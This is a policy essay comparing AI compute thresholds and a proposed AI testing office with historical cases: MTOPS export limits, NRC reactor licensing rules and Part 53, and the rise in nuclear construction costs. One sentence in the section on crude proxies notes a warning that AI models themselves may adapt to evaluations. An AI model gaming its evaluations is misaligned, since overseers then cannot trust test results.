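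China had to revise an early AI rule even sooner than Nevada. According to Neuillé (2025), *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, its internet regulator issued provisions on "deep synthesis" services on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The provisions required companies to label synthetic content and tell users about it. Hardly anyone outside China's regulators and some academics used the term "deep synthesis", and the technology was soon in far wider use than the rules had allowed for. A second set of rules, this time for "generative AI", took effect in August 2023. Neuillé calls the first attempt obsolete, but does not identify any chatbot that escaped it. The problem seems to have been more that the rules required too little than that their definition missed its target. The regulator, which could issue new rules without a legislature, added what was missing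 in only nine months.

### The limit on supercomputer exports

The United States restricted exports of powerful computers because other countries could use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. The government used a machine's speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), as a proxy for this risk, and anyone who wanted to export a machine above the limit needed a licence. This made sense in the early 1990s, when American companies built almost all of the world's few supercomputers, which ran at speeds in the low hundreds of MTOPS.

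The government then had to keep raising the limit. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace the changes in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. From 1996 onward, the figures are for countries such as China and Russia.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
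| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Winter and Bullock give the same figures but date the first limit to 1991 and the 85,000 MTOPS limit to 2000. By either set of dates, the limit rose more than 400-fold in about nine years. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. By then, a limit that had once identified supercomputers would have covered ordinary office computers.

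Regular increases in the limit might have kept up with faster computers, but they did not address clusters, in which many ordinary computers are linked to work as one machine. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The limit was then 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. In an idealised case, a weapons laboratory could buy 35 machines of 2,000 MTOPS each without a licence and connect them to reach 70,000. *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress, found that even the new limit of 28,000 was far below what a cluster could do.

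Changing the limit could not solve this, because it applied to each machine separately, while the government cared about the total computing power available to a weapons programme. A limit low enough to stop clusters would have covered the desktop computers people built them from. A higher limit let through both clusters and more powerful single machines.

Officials at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. The controls also had some effect for longer than their critics acknowledged. According to GAO's *Export Controls*, summarising its 1998 findings, countries such as China could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and American manufacturers reported no sales lost there to foreign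 competitors. The rule probably failed gradually as clusters improved.

Officials knew about the problem long before they fixed it. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that changes in technology had made MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. GAO and two other bodies called for its abolition in 2000 and 2001. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls, but he kept them because a defence law for 1998 required them. The House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing those provisions in May 2003. In February 2006 President Bush told Congress that he was replacing the formula with weighted teraflops, which counted trillions of operations per second (GAO 2006).

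The MTOPS controls are good evidence that a legislature can lock in a poor proxy. The President could change the limit, and repeatedly did, but could not drop the system without Congress. Some of the system's defenders sincerely thought an imperfect benchmark was better than none, so inertia does not fully explain the 2003 vote. The limit fitted the supercomputers of its day and became outdated when another technology overtook it. The case does not show that governments should have started later, because a limit first set in 1996 would have used much the same measure and failed for the same reason.

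### Where AI laws draw the line

Compute thresholds apply the same idea to AI. Developers have generally made models more capable by using more computation to train them, so the total number of training operations is a rough guide to what a model can do. Two thresholds recur in the laws, 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

- The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.
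- President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models above 10^26 operations. As Winter and Bullock note, it set a much lower line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
- California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, uses 10^26 and includes later fine-tuning in the count. Developers above the line must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.
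- New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, adopted California's figures for computation and revenue. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

The duties differ much more than the thresholds do. All of them are light compared with the licence that the MTOPS rules required, so a mistake about coverage does a company less harm. A developer that publishes an unnecessary safety plan wastes some staff time but can still sell its product.

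### Too wide and too narrow at once

Winter and Bullock argue that any compute threshold will soon become both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, because the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years and better methods reduce the amount that a given capability requires.

An example shows how falling computation prices and falling computation requirements combine. Suppose a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and produces a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose also that the price of computation halves every two years, and the computation needed for that capability halves every year.

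| | Today | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a run of 10^26 operations | $100 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| Operations needed for the dangerous capability | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Cost of the dangerous capability | $100 million | $12.5 million | $1.6 million |

After four years, a developer can produce the dangerous model for $1.6 million without crossing even the European threshold. A film studio can afford a run of 10^26 operations to make a video generator, and would then have to comply with rules meant for other kinds of models.

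The table's rate of improvement is an assumption, but not an extreme one. Winter and Bullock cite a simple image classifier whose training cost fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021, a factor of 200. At the rate they use for falling computing prices, cheaper computation accounts for a factor of 4, which leaves about 50 for better methods. The table assumes a factor of only 16 over four years. However, an image classifier is much simpler than a chatbot, so its rate of improvement may be a poor guide to a chatbot's.

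Under-inclusion follows directly from the arithmetic. The case for over-inclusion is weaker because it depends on the rule's purpose. If 10^26 operations were enough for a dangerous model today, the same number with better methods should produce an even more capable one in four years. More companies would cross the threshold, but that might just mean that more companies had dangerous models. The threshold would be too broad where it covered specialised systems like the video generator, or if the legislature wanted to single out the few most advanced models, where new dangers are likely to appear first.

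The threshold is already serving that second purpose less well. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by June 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4 became the first. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above that line by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with the number of new models above each line growing every year. A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would catch a steadier number, about 14 to 16 new models a year, but it would let a model drop out of coverage just because someone else had trained a bigger one.

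### Capability that training computation does not measure

A model's performance also depends on how much computation it uses to answer. Developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes more computation and often makes the answers much better. Compute thresholds exclude all of this computation.

The Chinese company DeepSeek supplied an early example in January 2025. Its V3 model had 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The usual estimate of training compute is six times the product of these two numbers, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to reason at length and called the result R1. The company reported that R1 scored 80% on a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, up from 39% for V3.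 The additional training used little compute compared with the original run, so R1 also stayed below the threshold. The gain came partly from that training and partly from the longer answers, and almost none of it would have shown up in the training compute that the threshold measures.

The MTOPS rules measured a single machine when the danger lay in many machines together, and compute thresholds have a similar problem. They measure the training of a single model, but a user may get a dangerous result by running the model for longer on each problem, running many copies of it or connecting it to better tools. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would have covered DeepSeek's models, along with many harmless ones, but still would not have measured what users do with them. An agency with power to adjust the threshold could follow the trend in training compute, but it would need a different unit to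 account for how models are used.

The parallel is imperfect. Anyone could assemble a cluster from parts that each fell below the MTOPS limit, but no amount of thinking time makes a very weak model dangerous, and the ability to reason usefully at length depends on the underlying model. Training computation should therefore remain informative for longer than MTOPS did after clusters spread. How much longer is unknown, and R1's results suggest that it could differ by subject, with mathematics among the first subjects where training computation stops being informative.

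### The cost test in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a cost threshold meant to limit over-inclusion. The bill would have covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The cost threshold was meant to reassure universities and small companies that the law would never apply to them.

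The cost test made the gaps worse because a model had to meet both conditions. In the calculation above, a run of 10^26 operations costs $50 million after two years, so the bill would no longer have covered it. After four years a developer could have used almost 4 × 10^26 operations, along with better methods, and stayed exempt. The effective compute threshold would have risen automatically as dangerous models became cheaper, which is the opposite of what a safety law should do. Newsom raised a similar objection when he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill targeted.

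The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also included a $100 million test, which the final text replaced with the revenue figure. A revenue threshold protects small companies more directly and does not depend on the price of chips, but it can miss a well-funded start-up that trains a very large model before it has sold anything.

### When a crude proxy is good enough

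In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang and Barocas (2025) propose regulating particular uses of AI and their effects, and using technical thresholds sparingly. They observe that people use the same model to write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants, and that these uses share little except the model's technical properties. Regulators who want one rule for all of them end up relying on computation or model size, which are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm.

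The argument for regulating uses is convincing for hiring or legal advice, but it fits the purpose of the Model Testing Office less well. A rule about uses applies when somebody uses the model, and a person who wants to start an epidemic will not obey it. The Office is also concerned with a few extreme dangers that tend to grow with a model's general ability, so computation is a better guide to them than to harm in general.

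Computation has practical advantages too. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but a model's capabilities become clear only after it has been built and tested. Testing is slow enough that METR cannot cover every release. An office that cannot test every model needs a quick way to decide which to examine first, and a threshold that is wrong a third of the time could still be very useful for that.

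The threshold would be much less useful as the final word on which models are safe. If the law exempts everything below it, the law permits any dangerous model the threshold misses, and companies will design models to stay under it. When the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its leading chips to fall just within the rules and kept selling them there. The Soviet Union similarly worked around the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", by planning missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a full circle. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that AI evaluations also lose their value as developers, and even the models themselves, adapt to them.

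The Commerce Department closed the gap in the chip rules in October 2023 and waived the usual 30-day wait. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, promised that if companies redesigned a chip to get around the new limits, she would control its export "the very next day". The first correction had taken a year, and Nvidia had sold the modified chips in the meantime. A year is fast for a regulator, but a threshold for AI models could miss several generations in that time.

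The AI Act partly addresses this. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue that it is not one. A poorly chosen threshold therefore does less damage, because it determines only who starts with the burden of proof. But the Commission can use this power well only if its staff can recognise a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The Model Testing Office would need the same skill, whatever threshold was chosen.

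## Methods fitted to one technology: light-water rules and new reactor designs

Even if the Model Testing Office covers the right models, its methods may suit only one kind of AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has had a similar problem for decades. Its purpose of ensuring that nuclear plants adequately protect public health and safety fits any reactor, but many of its detailed rules fit only light-water reactors, which make up the current US fleet. *Part 53*, the NRC's guide to its newest licensing rules, quotes the agency as telling Congress in 2012 that its safety philosophy applied to every technology, but that the "specific and prescriptive aspects" of its regulations "clearly focus on the current fleet".

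### What the old rules take for granted

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel and to slow neutrons so that they keep splitting uranium atoms. The fuel is uranium oxide pellets stacked inside thin metal tubes. The water is far hotter than its normal boiling point, so the plant must keep it under high pressure. If a large pipe breaks, the water flashes into steam and escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which can melt if nothing cools it.

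Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, the oldest set of rules for licensing reactors, requires an applicant to calculate what would happen after a pipe break and show that emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. This calculation makes no sense for a reactor without those tubes. A gas-cooled reactor may use helium, which cannot boil away, and fuel with ceramic coatings. Many molten-salt designs dissolve the fuel in the hot liquid that carries the heat, so the fuel is already molten in normal operation. These reactors have other dangers. The National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023) mentions corrosion and salt freezing in the pipes, and a limit on tube temperature would not prevent either.

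Light-water plants also need a containment, a massive reinforced-concrete building that holds in radioactive material if everything else fails. It has to be strong enough to withstand the pressure of escaping steam. Some newer designs run at close to atmospheric pressure and hold much less radioactive material. Their developers say they can do without the building, which would save a lot of money.

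Part 50 also sets a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift, based on how many reactors and control rooms the plant has. This minimum makes sense for large plants whose staff may have to act quickly in an emergency, but it is harder to justify for a small reactor that would shut down and cool itself without anyone's help.

The coolant rule applies only to light-water reactors, so the designer of a gas-cooled reactor can ignore it but must agree with the NRC on what to analyse instead. The staffing rule has no such limit, so a designer who wants a smaller crew needs an exemption. The NRC can grant one if it is lawful, it poses no undue risk to the public, and special circumstances justify it. The regulations count it as a special circumstance if applying the rule would not serve its underlying purpose. An applicant can therefore argue that a rule is misspecified, in Winter and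 Bullock's sense, and ask the NRC for an exemption from it.

But the applicant has to argue this with evidence for each rule, and may spend heavily before learning whether the NRC accepts the argument. According to the National Academies, a full licence can cost many tens of millions of dollars in NRC fees and many hundreds of millions in tests, analyses and documents. NRC staff suggested in a draft paper on non-light-water designs that a special order or rule for a single design could replace some exemptions, though this too would take resources and long discussions before the application.

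### The Xe-100 in Texas

One example is the Xe-100, a helium-cooled reactor designed by the company X-energy. A subsidiary of the chemical company Dow wants to build four of them at its Seadrift site in Texas. Together they would produce 320 megawatts of electricity.

X-energy had to start by writing its own design criteria. Part 50 lists general criteria for water-cooled plants, and the NRC has published guidance on adapting them to other reactors. X-energy used this guidance to draft criteria for the Xe-100. The NRC reported on its audit of the draft in April 2023, and X-energy submitted a third revision in February 2024. NRC staff then assessed that revision in *Final Safety Evaluation Regarding the X Energy, LLC., Xe-100 Principal Design Criteria*. All this happened before anyone had applied to build an Xe-100 plant.

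The Xe-100 replaces the usual containment building with what the NRC calls a functional containment, a set of barriers that together keep radioactive material in. Layers of coating surround each kernel of fuel, a solid matrix holds the coated particles together, and the vessels and pipes that contain the helium form the outermost barrier. The safety case therefore depends much more on fuel quality than on the strength of a building.

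X-energy proposed a method for working out how many control-room operators the plant needs, partly to support exemptions from the staffing rule. It also wanted to use a new kind of operator, with a simpler licence, for reactors that can deal with accidents without human action. This kind of operator existed only in the draft of Part 53, the new rules the NRC was then writing. NRC staff answered that the idea seemed viable in principle under the old rules, but that X-energy would need exemptions from the operator licensing rules and would have to justify each one.

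Dow's subsidiary applied for a construction permit under Part 50 on 31 March 2025, and the NRC granted it on 10 November 2026, just over 19 months later. It was the first construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in the United States in nearly 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). The plant still needs an operating licence. A Part 50 construction permit requires only a general description of the design, so the NRC can leave much of the detail, including crew size, until it reviews the operating licence application.

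The old rules evidently still allowed a different kind of reactor. In March 2026 the NRC had also approved a construction permit for TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming under Part 50. POWER Magazine's *A Historic First* reports that the technical review took less than 18 months, nine months less than the NRC had first estimated. TerraPower used a safety analysis method that the nuclear industry had developed for such designs and the NRC had endorsed in 2020. New guidance and a willing staff had done much to adapt Part 50 before any new rule existed.

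A poor fit is not always the reason an application fails. Oklo, which was developing a very small reactor, thought the industry's method was too complicated for its design and submitted a simpler analysis. The NRC said it was prepared to evaluate this analysis, but ended the review because it judged that Oklo had not adequately answered its requests for information.

### Seventy years of repairs

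The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued Part 50 in 1956. The NRC added an alternative, Part 52, in 1989. Under Part 50, a company gets permission to build a plant and later to operate it, and may have to rebuild parts of a nearly finished plant if the regulator objects at the second stage. Part 52 allows a single licence for both, and lets a manufacturer get a standard design approved once for many sites. Part 52 changed the order of the decisions but kept most of the light-water assumptions. It also created a smaller lock-in, since approval tends to freeze a design early, and a builder who discovers a problem during construction may need the NRC's permission to fix it.

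The NRC had long known that other reactors would need different rules. It published a policy on advanced reactors in 1986 and invited comments on a more general approach in 2006. But it did not begin writing a full alternative until the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act became law in January 2019. The Act required the NRC to produce a "technology-inclusive" framework by the end of 2027, using methods flexible enough for a variety of reactors.

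In September 2022, NRC staff released a long draft, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, which offered applicants two routes. Framework A relied on probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers work through the ways a plant could fail and estimate how likely and how harmful each would be. Some developers had objected that this was excessive for simple designs, or unsuitable for countries where they hoped to sell. The staff therefore added Framework B, which kept the traditional approach of Parts 50 and 52 but removed the features specific to light-water reactors.

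The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, thought the draft a failure. In *NRC Staff Whiffs On Nuclear Licensing Modernization*, it complained that the draft ran to 1,252 pages, twice as long as either existing framework, and largely copied the old rules. Under the draft, a developer still had to provide several barriers against radiation even if the worst possible accident could release very little. A simplified analysis for small reactors assumed that this worst accident would happen every year of the plant's life. In a survey by two industry groups, 85% of advanced reactor developers said they would rather use Parts 50 and 52.

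The survey concerned an earlier draft, before the staff added Framework B, and developers have an interest in lighter rules. But the complaint about copying has some support in the draft itself, which says that Framework B "largely replicates yet modifies" the existing approach. The staff also noted that they had spent a few years on Part 53, while the old rules had developed over decades. Officials who must write new rules quickly and guarantee the same level of safety will naturally borrow from rules they trust.

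The NRC published a formal proposal in October 2024 and took comments until the end of February 2025. It approved the final rule on 25 March 2026, and the rule took effect on 29 April. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that by then the agency was also carrying out the "wholesale revision" of its regulations that President Trump had ordered in 2025.

### What Part 53 changes

Developers can still choose Part 50 or 52 instead of Part 53, which sets fewer requirements for the plant's components and more for the safety of the plant as a whole. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, says developers will no longer need exemptions from requirements meant for other technologies.

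| Subject | Older rules | Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | General design criteria and prescribed analyses, mostly for water-cooled plants | The applicant identifies what could go wrong with its own design |
| Containment | A strong, nearly leak-tight building | Any set of barriers that effectively limits releases |
| Operators | A fixed minimum for each shift | A crew that suits the technology |
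| Single failures | Safety systems must still work if any one component fails, however unlikely that is | The applicant weighs failures by their risk, but usually may not rely on a single safeguard |

The Breakthrough Institute now considers Part 53 usable, though "with constraints". Its paper *Part 53* compares the old approach to a law that requires every vehicle to have four wheels. Such a law works for cars but excludes motorcycles, and a better one would require that vehicles be able to steer and brake. The think tank still objects that the NRC has not said clearly how safe is safe enough. Applicants may propose their own measures of risk, but they cannot be sure what the staff will accept and will probably fall back on established benchmarks. They also may not directly rely on approvals that the NRC gave under Parts 50 and 52.

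Part of this uncertainty comes with flexible rules. When a rule prescribes a component, a company knows exactly what to build. The National Academies found that operators of existing plants value the stability of such rules and are wary of sweeping changes. First American Nuclear (2026), which is developing a reactor cooled by lead and bismuth, even advertises that its design can get a licence under the existing rules.

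The Breakthrough Institute judges the rule mainly by whether developers can use it, which is a separate question from whether it keeps reactors safe. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety warned in 2019 of a tendency to believe that new designs are perfect. Sodium-cooled reactors, for example, remove the danger of high-pressure steam, but sodium reacts with air and water, and past plants have had leaks and fires. Under Part 53, the NRC relies more on applicants to identify such dangers and on its own staff to notice any the applicants miss.

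Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that an NRC official expected reviews under Part 53 to take 18 months or less and to cost applicants perhaps half as much. Nobody can check this yet, because no formal application seems to have been reported by November 2026, although several developers had told the agency they were interested. Tomorrow's World Today's *Nuclear Startup Seeks Licensing For its Thorium-Fueled Reactors* reports that AMPERA, a startup with a small thorium-fuelled design, has notified the NRC that it intends to seek a licence and has praised the new rules. Its reactor is subcritical, meaning its fuel cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. In its 2022 draft, the NRC had removed the words "in a self-supporting chain reaction" from the definition of a reactor to avoid excluding some machines of this kind.

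### Premature or aged

Most of the light-water assumptions date from after 1956, when the country had yet to open its first full-scale nuclear power station, so founding early does not seem to have caused most of the misfit. The Atomic Energy Commission adopted the general design criteria in 1971 and the emergency cooling rule in 1974. By then utilities had ordered dozens of light-water reactors and the staff had years of experience with them. The rules became more specific as the regulator learned more about the design that had succeeded.

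Part 50 is therefore closer to an aged mandate than a premature one, although light-water reactors still make up the whole operating fleet. Other designs were also foreseeable, since the government had issued a permit for a gas-cooled reactor in the 1960s. The officials who wrote the detailed rules knew that other designs existed but wrote for the one that companies were building.

Founding the regulator later would not have prevented this, since a regulator founded in 1970 would have written its rules for light-water reactors from the start. Putting less detail in the rules might have helped, but would have been difficult at the time. Part 53 depends on methods of estimating the risk of a whole plant that engineers developed only after the early rules were in place. Without those methods, the regulator had to rely on engineering judgement and specify the plant's parts.

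The NRC has less excuse for keeping the rules so long after better methods existed. The light-water details were mostly in the agency's own regulations, which it could change without a new statute, yet 20 years passed between its 2006 request for comments and the final rule. The National Academies' account suggests some reasons for the delay. Companies with existing plants wanted stability. Fees from applicants and licensees covered more than 90% of the agency's budget, and it seemed unfair to charge those companies for rules that would help their competitors, so Congress eventually funded some of the work separately. The NRC had also hired staff in the 2000s for a wave of new reactors that never came, which may have made it cautious about doing so again.

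The harm from the delay is uncertain. In 2022 the Breakthrough Institute said that no new commercial design licensed by the NRC had ever gone into operation. But that included light-water designs, which the rules fitted well. Rising construction costs and weak demand would have held back new reactors under almost any rules.

### The same pattern in an AI testing office

Large language models are now in roughly the position of light-water reactors around 1970, as the successful design on which regulators are gaining most of their experience. Suppose the legislature takes the advice to write little into the Model Testing Office's founding law and gives it only a purpose and a right to test models. The staff would still have to write procedures, and each year they would get better at testing models that companies finish training before release. If a developer then built a system that kept learning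 from its users, the Office might have ten years of detailed rules about testing before release and almost none about what happens afterwards.

Starting later would not avoid this, because founders in 2030 would know more about language models and could write more detailed rules for them. The nuclear case therefore gives little support for waiting. It does support the premise that mandates are hard to change. A short, flexible statute does not solve this problem, because the regulator was free to replace the methods that lasted. The Office would need a budget and staff to study systems that no company has yet asked it to approve.

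Outdated methods mostly delay new reactor designs, but in AI they may let dangerous systems through. Nobody may run a power reactor without a licence, so when the rules do not suit a new design, the developer has to wait and prove that it is safe. Most AI laws require no licence, so if the Office's methods do not suit a new system, the developer can usually release it anyway, and the Office may report that the system passed. Where a government does require a licence for the most dangerous AI, something like the NRC's exemption process would be useful despite its burden, because it makes the developer of an unusual system explain to the regulator why the ordinary tests do not apply.

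Rules that fit every design are also easier to write for reactors than for AI. Part 53 can drop many requirements for components because radiation dose means the same thing for every reactor. In the accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand, a person at the edge of the site may receive no more than 25 rem in two hours, whether the coolant is water, helium or salt. AI has no equivalent unit. A legislature can tell the Office to keep the risk of a man-made epidemic low, but nobody knows how to measure that risk in a way that works for any AI system, so for now the staff would have to use tests designed for particular kinds of AI.

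## Requirements that tighten and seldom loosen: the nuclear cost record

The regulatory ratchet is the tendency of regulators to add requirements after each problem and seldom remove them. It concerns how strict the rules become, while the light-water problem concerns what kind of machine they assume. The NRC's limit of 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit on metal fuel tubes is an example of the light-water problem, because it suits only one kind of reactor. It would also be an example of the ratchet if the agency cut the limit to 2,000 degrees after an accident and never raised it again, even after experiments had shown that 2,200 was safe. Part 53 addresses the light-water problem by letting developers choose their own safeguards, but the NRC could still demand a little more safety from every design each year.

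Critics of nuclear regulation often blame the steep rise in the cost of American reactors from the 1970s onward on requirements that tightened and seldom loosened. If they are right, an AI institution that starts with a light mandate could still end up far stricter than anyone intended. But that would be a reason against founding it early only if founding it early made the tightening worse.

### Why a regulator might keep adding requirements

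One proposed reason is that legislators blame the NRC if a reactor it licensed melts down, but nobody holds it responsible for deaths from coal smoke when strict rules persuade a company to build a coal plant instead. An official who drops a requirement therefore risks a lot and gains little. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because an official who cared only about safety would also tighten the rules after learning of a new danger.

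Radiation rules may have the same effect. The NRC sets maximum doses for workers and the public. For 50 years it has also required plants, hospitals and laboratories to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) beneath those maximums, according to KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*. ALARA relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at very small doses, so that any further reduction is worth making.

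Suppose a plant's workers will receive 1,000 person-rem over its lifetime (one person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person). Each layer of shielding costs $100,000 and halves the remaining dose. The first layer avoids 500 person-rem at $200 each, the third avoids 125 at $800 each, and the tenth avoids about one, for roughly $100,000. If the price were fixed at $1,000 per person-rem, the owner would build three layers and stop. The NRC did set that price in 1975 for equipment that reduces routine releases from light-water plants. Where the only standard is the word "reasonably", the owner and the inspector have to argue about each layer, and the inspector can justifiably ask more of an owner who has more money.

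The third proposed mechanism is timing. A reactor takes six years or more to build, so a new requirement may arrive after workers have poured the concrete. They then have to tear out finished work while engineers redraw the plans and the owner pays interest on a plant that earns nothing. A change can therefore cost far more during construction than it would have at the design stage.

### What drove up American costs

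*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined the cost of 107 American plants, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost of a plant relative to its output more than doubled. Engineers usually expect the opposite, because companies should learn from repeating a design. Four standard reactor designs were common enough to test this. All of them became more expensive as companies built more, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. A lack of standard reactors therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although plants with the same reactor still differed in other ways.

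For the years 1976 to 1987, the researchers had detailed accounts, divided into 61 items, for one type of plant whose reactor design stayed the same. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase in cost. Regulation was not the only likely cause. In 1988 the accounts' compilers listed the growing number of safety rules and standards first, but they also listed owners' reactions to those rules, engineers who finished their drawings too late for the builders, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. They did not estimate how much each had contributed.

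To get such estimates, Eash-Gates and colleagues wrote the cost of the containment building as a formula with terms for its dimensions, the price of materials and the speed of the workers, and calculated how much each term had added. They then used patents, journal articles and surveys of workers to trace these changes to broader causes.

The direct cost of the building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Until 1987 the main reason was slower work, since workers installed 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour at the end of the period than at the beginning. After 1987 the main reason was a new design with a steel shell five times as thick. Westinghouse had separated the shell from the surrounding concrete so that air could cool it in an accident without an operator's help.

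The researchers attribute about 30% of the increase over the whole period to safety inspection and quality control that interfered with work on the site, about 40% to other declines in construction performance, and about 30% to research and development, which includes the new design. The 30% for safety interference is probably closer to a minimum than a maximum for the effect of regulation, because safety also influenced the new design and may have caused some of the other delays. But these shares cover only the containment building, which accounted for 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, and they may be different for the rest of the plant.

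Productivity fell by about 14% in American construction generally, but five to six times as fast at nuclear sites. In one set of interviews, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked materials and tools, had too little room to work, or had to wait for other crews. These problems suggest poor management, but crews also wait when the NRC orders a redesign, so the two causes are difficult to separate.

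In *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) compared two model plants of 1987 and estimated how much each organisation involved had contributed to the difference between them. One plant had the median cost of about $2.5 billion before interest and took 98 months to build. The other represented a few of the cheapest projects, at about $1.5 billion and 72 months.

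| Who caused it | Share of the extra cost | Share of the extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 41% | 28% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26% | 19% |
| The regulator | 22% | 13% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11% | 40% |

Forsyth and colleagues call this a stylised exercise, and much of the regulator's share comes from their assumption that the regulator is responsible for all the rework caused by an unfinished design. A company can also cause such rework by starting to build too soon. Both plants also faced the same regulator in the same period, so the comparison can help explain why one project went worse than the other, but it would miss any requirement that made both more expensive. The 22% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much decades of tightening added to the cost of a plant.

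### Costs in France, South Korea and elsewhere

If the American regulator was the main problem, countries with other regulators should have done better. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives overnight costs, which leave out interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built in the world. Costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and in some countries and periods they fell. The paper concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

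South Korea was their best example, where costs fell continuously. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute. Its summary of the paper, also called *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, notes that South Korea began with large imported reactors and that a single utility designs, builds, owns and runs all its plants. The institute thinks stable regulation, standard designs and putting several reactors on one site help keep costs down, but it does not estimate how much each contributes.

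Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected the method and the conclusion. They argued that overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, are misleading for a technology that takes so long to build. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 65% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1970s, up from about 35% a decade earlier. Overnight costs therefore leave out much of the cost of delay, including any delay that regulators caused.

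Koomey and colleagues also questioned the data. The French figures came from the state auditors, who had left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Adding those costs and the €23 billion of interest that the French utility reported raises the total from €73 billion to €106 billion. The South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility, and nobody had independently audited them. Koomey and colleagues read the data for the other six countries as showing that overnight costs did not fall in the modern era. They also complained that Lovering and colleagues had not released their data. The Breakthrough Institute now offers it for download, so others can check the calculations, but this does not replace an independent audit of the South Korean figures.

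The two groups disagree less about the United States, where both find a steep rise, though neither says how much of it came from regulation. French costs rose too, even though a single utility built the plants and used only a few designs, and this is evidence against blaming the NRC alone. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research that found costs fell in France when the same firm built several plants of the same model, so standard designs probably slowed the rise. French regulators may also have tightened their rules, but none of these studies measures that. The American ratchet may explain part of the gap between the two countries, as may the large number of American utilities and builders.

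### Early founding or Three Mile Island

The United States began regulating civilian reactors in the 1950s, long before costs became a problem. Overnight costs appear to have fallen among the demonstration plants of the 1950s and early 1960s, and again among the plants manufacturers sold for a fixed price between 1964 and 1967. Koomey and colleagues think these reactors were too small or unusual to be a good guide to later ones. They may be right, but the early record does not show that having a regulator made costs rise from the start.

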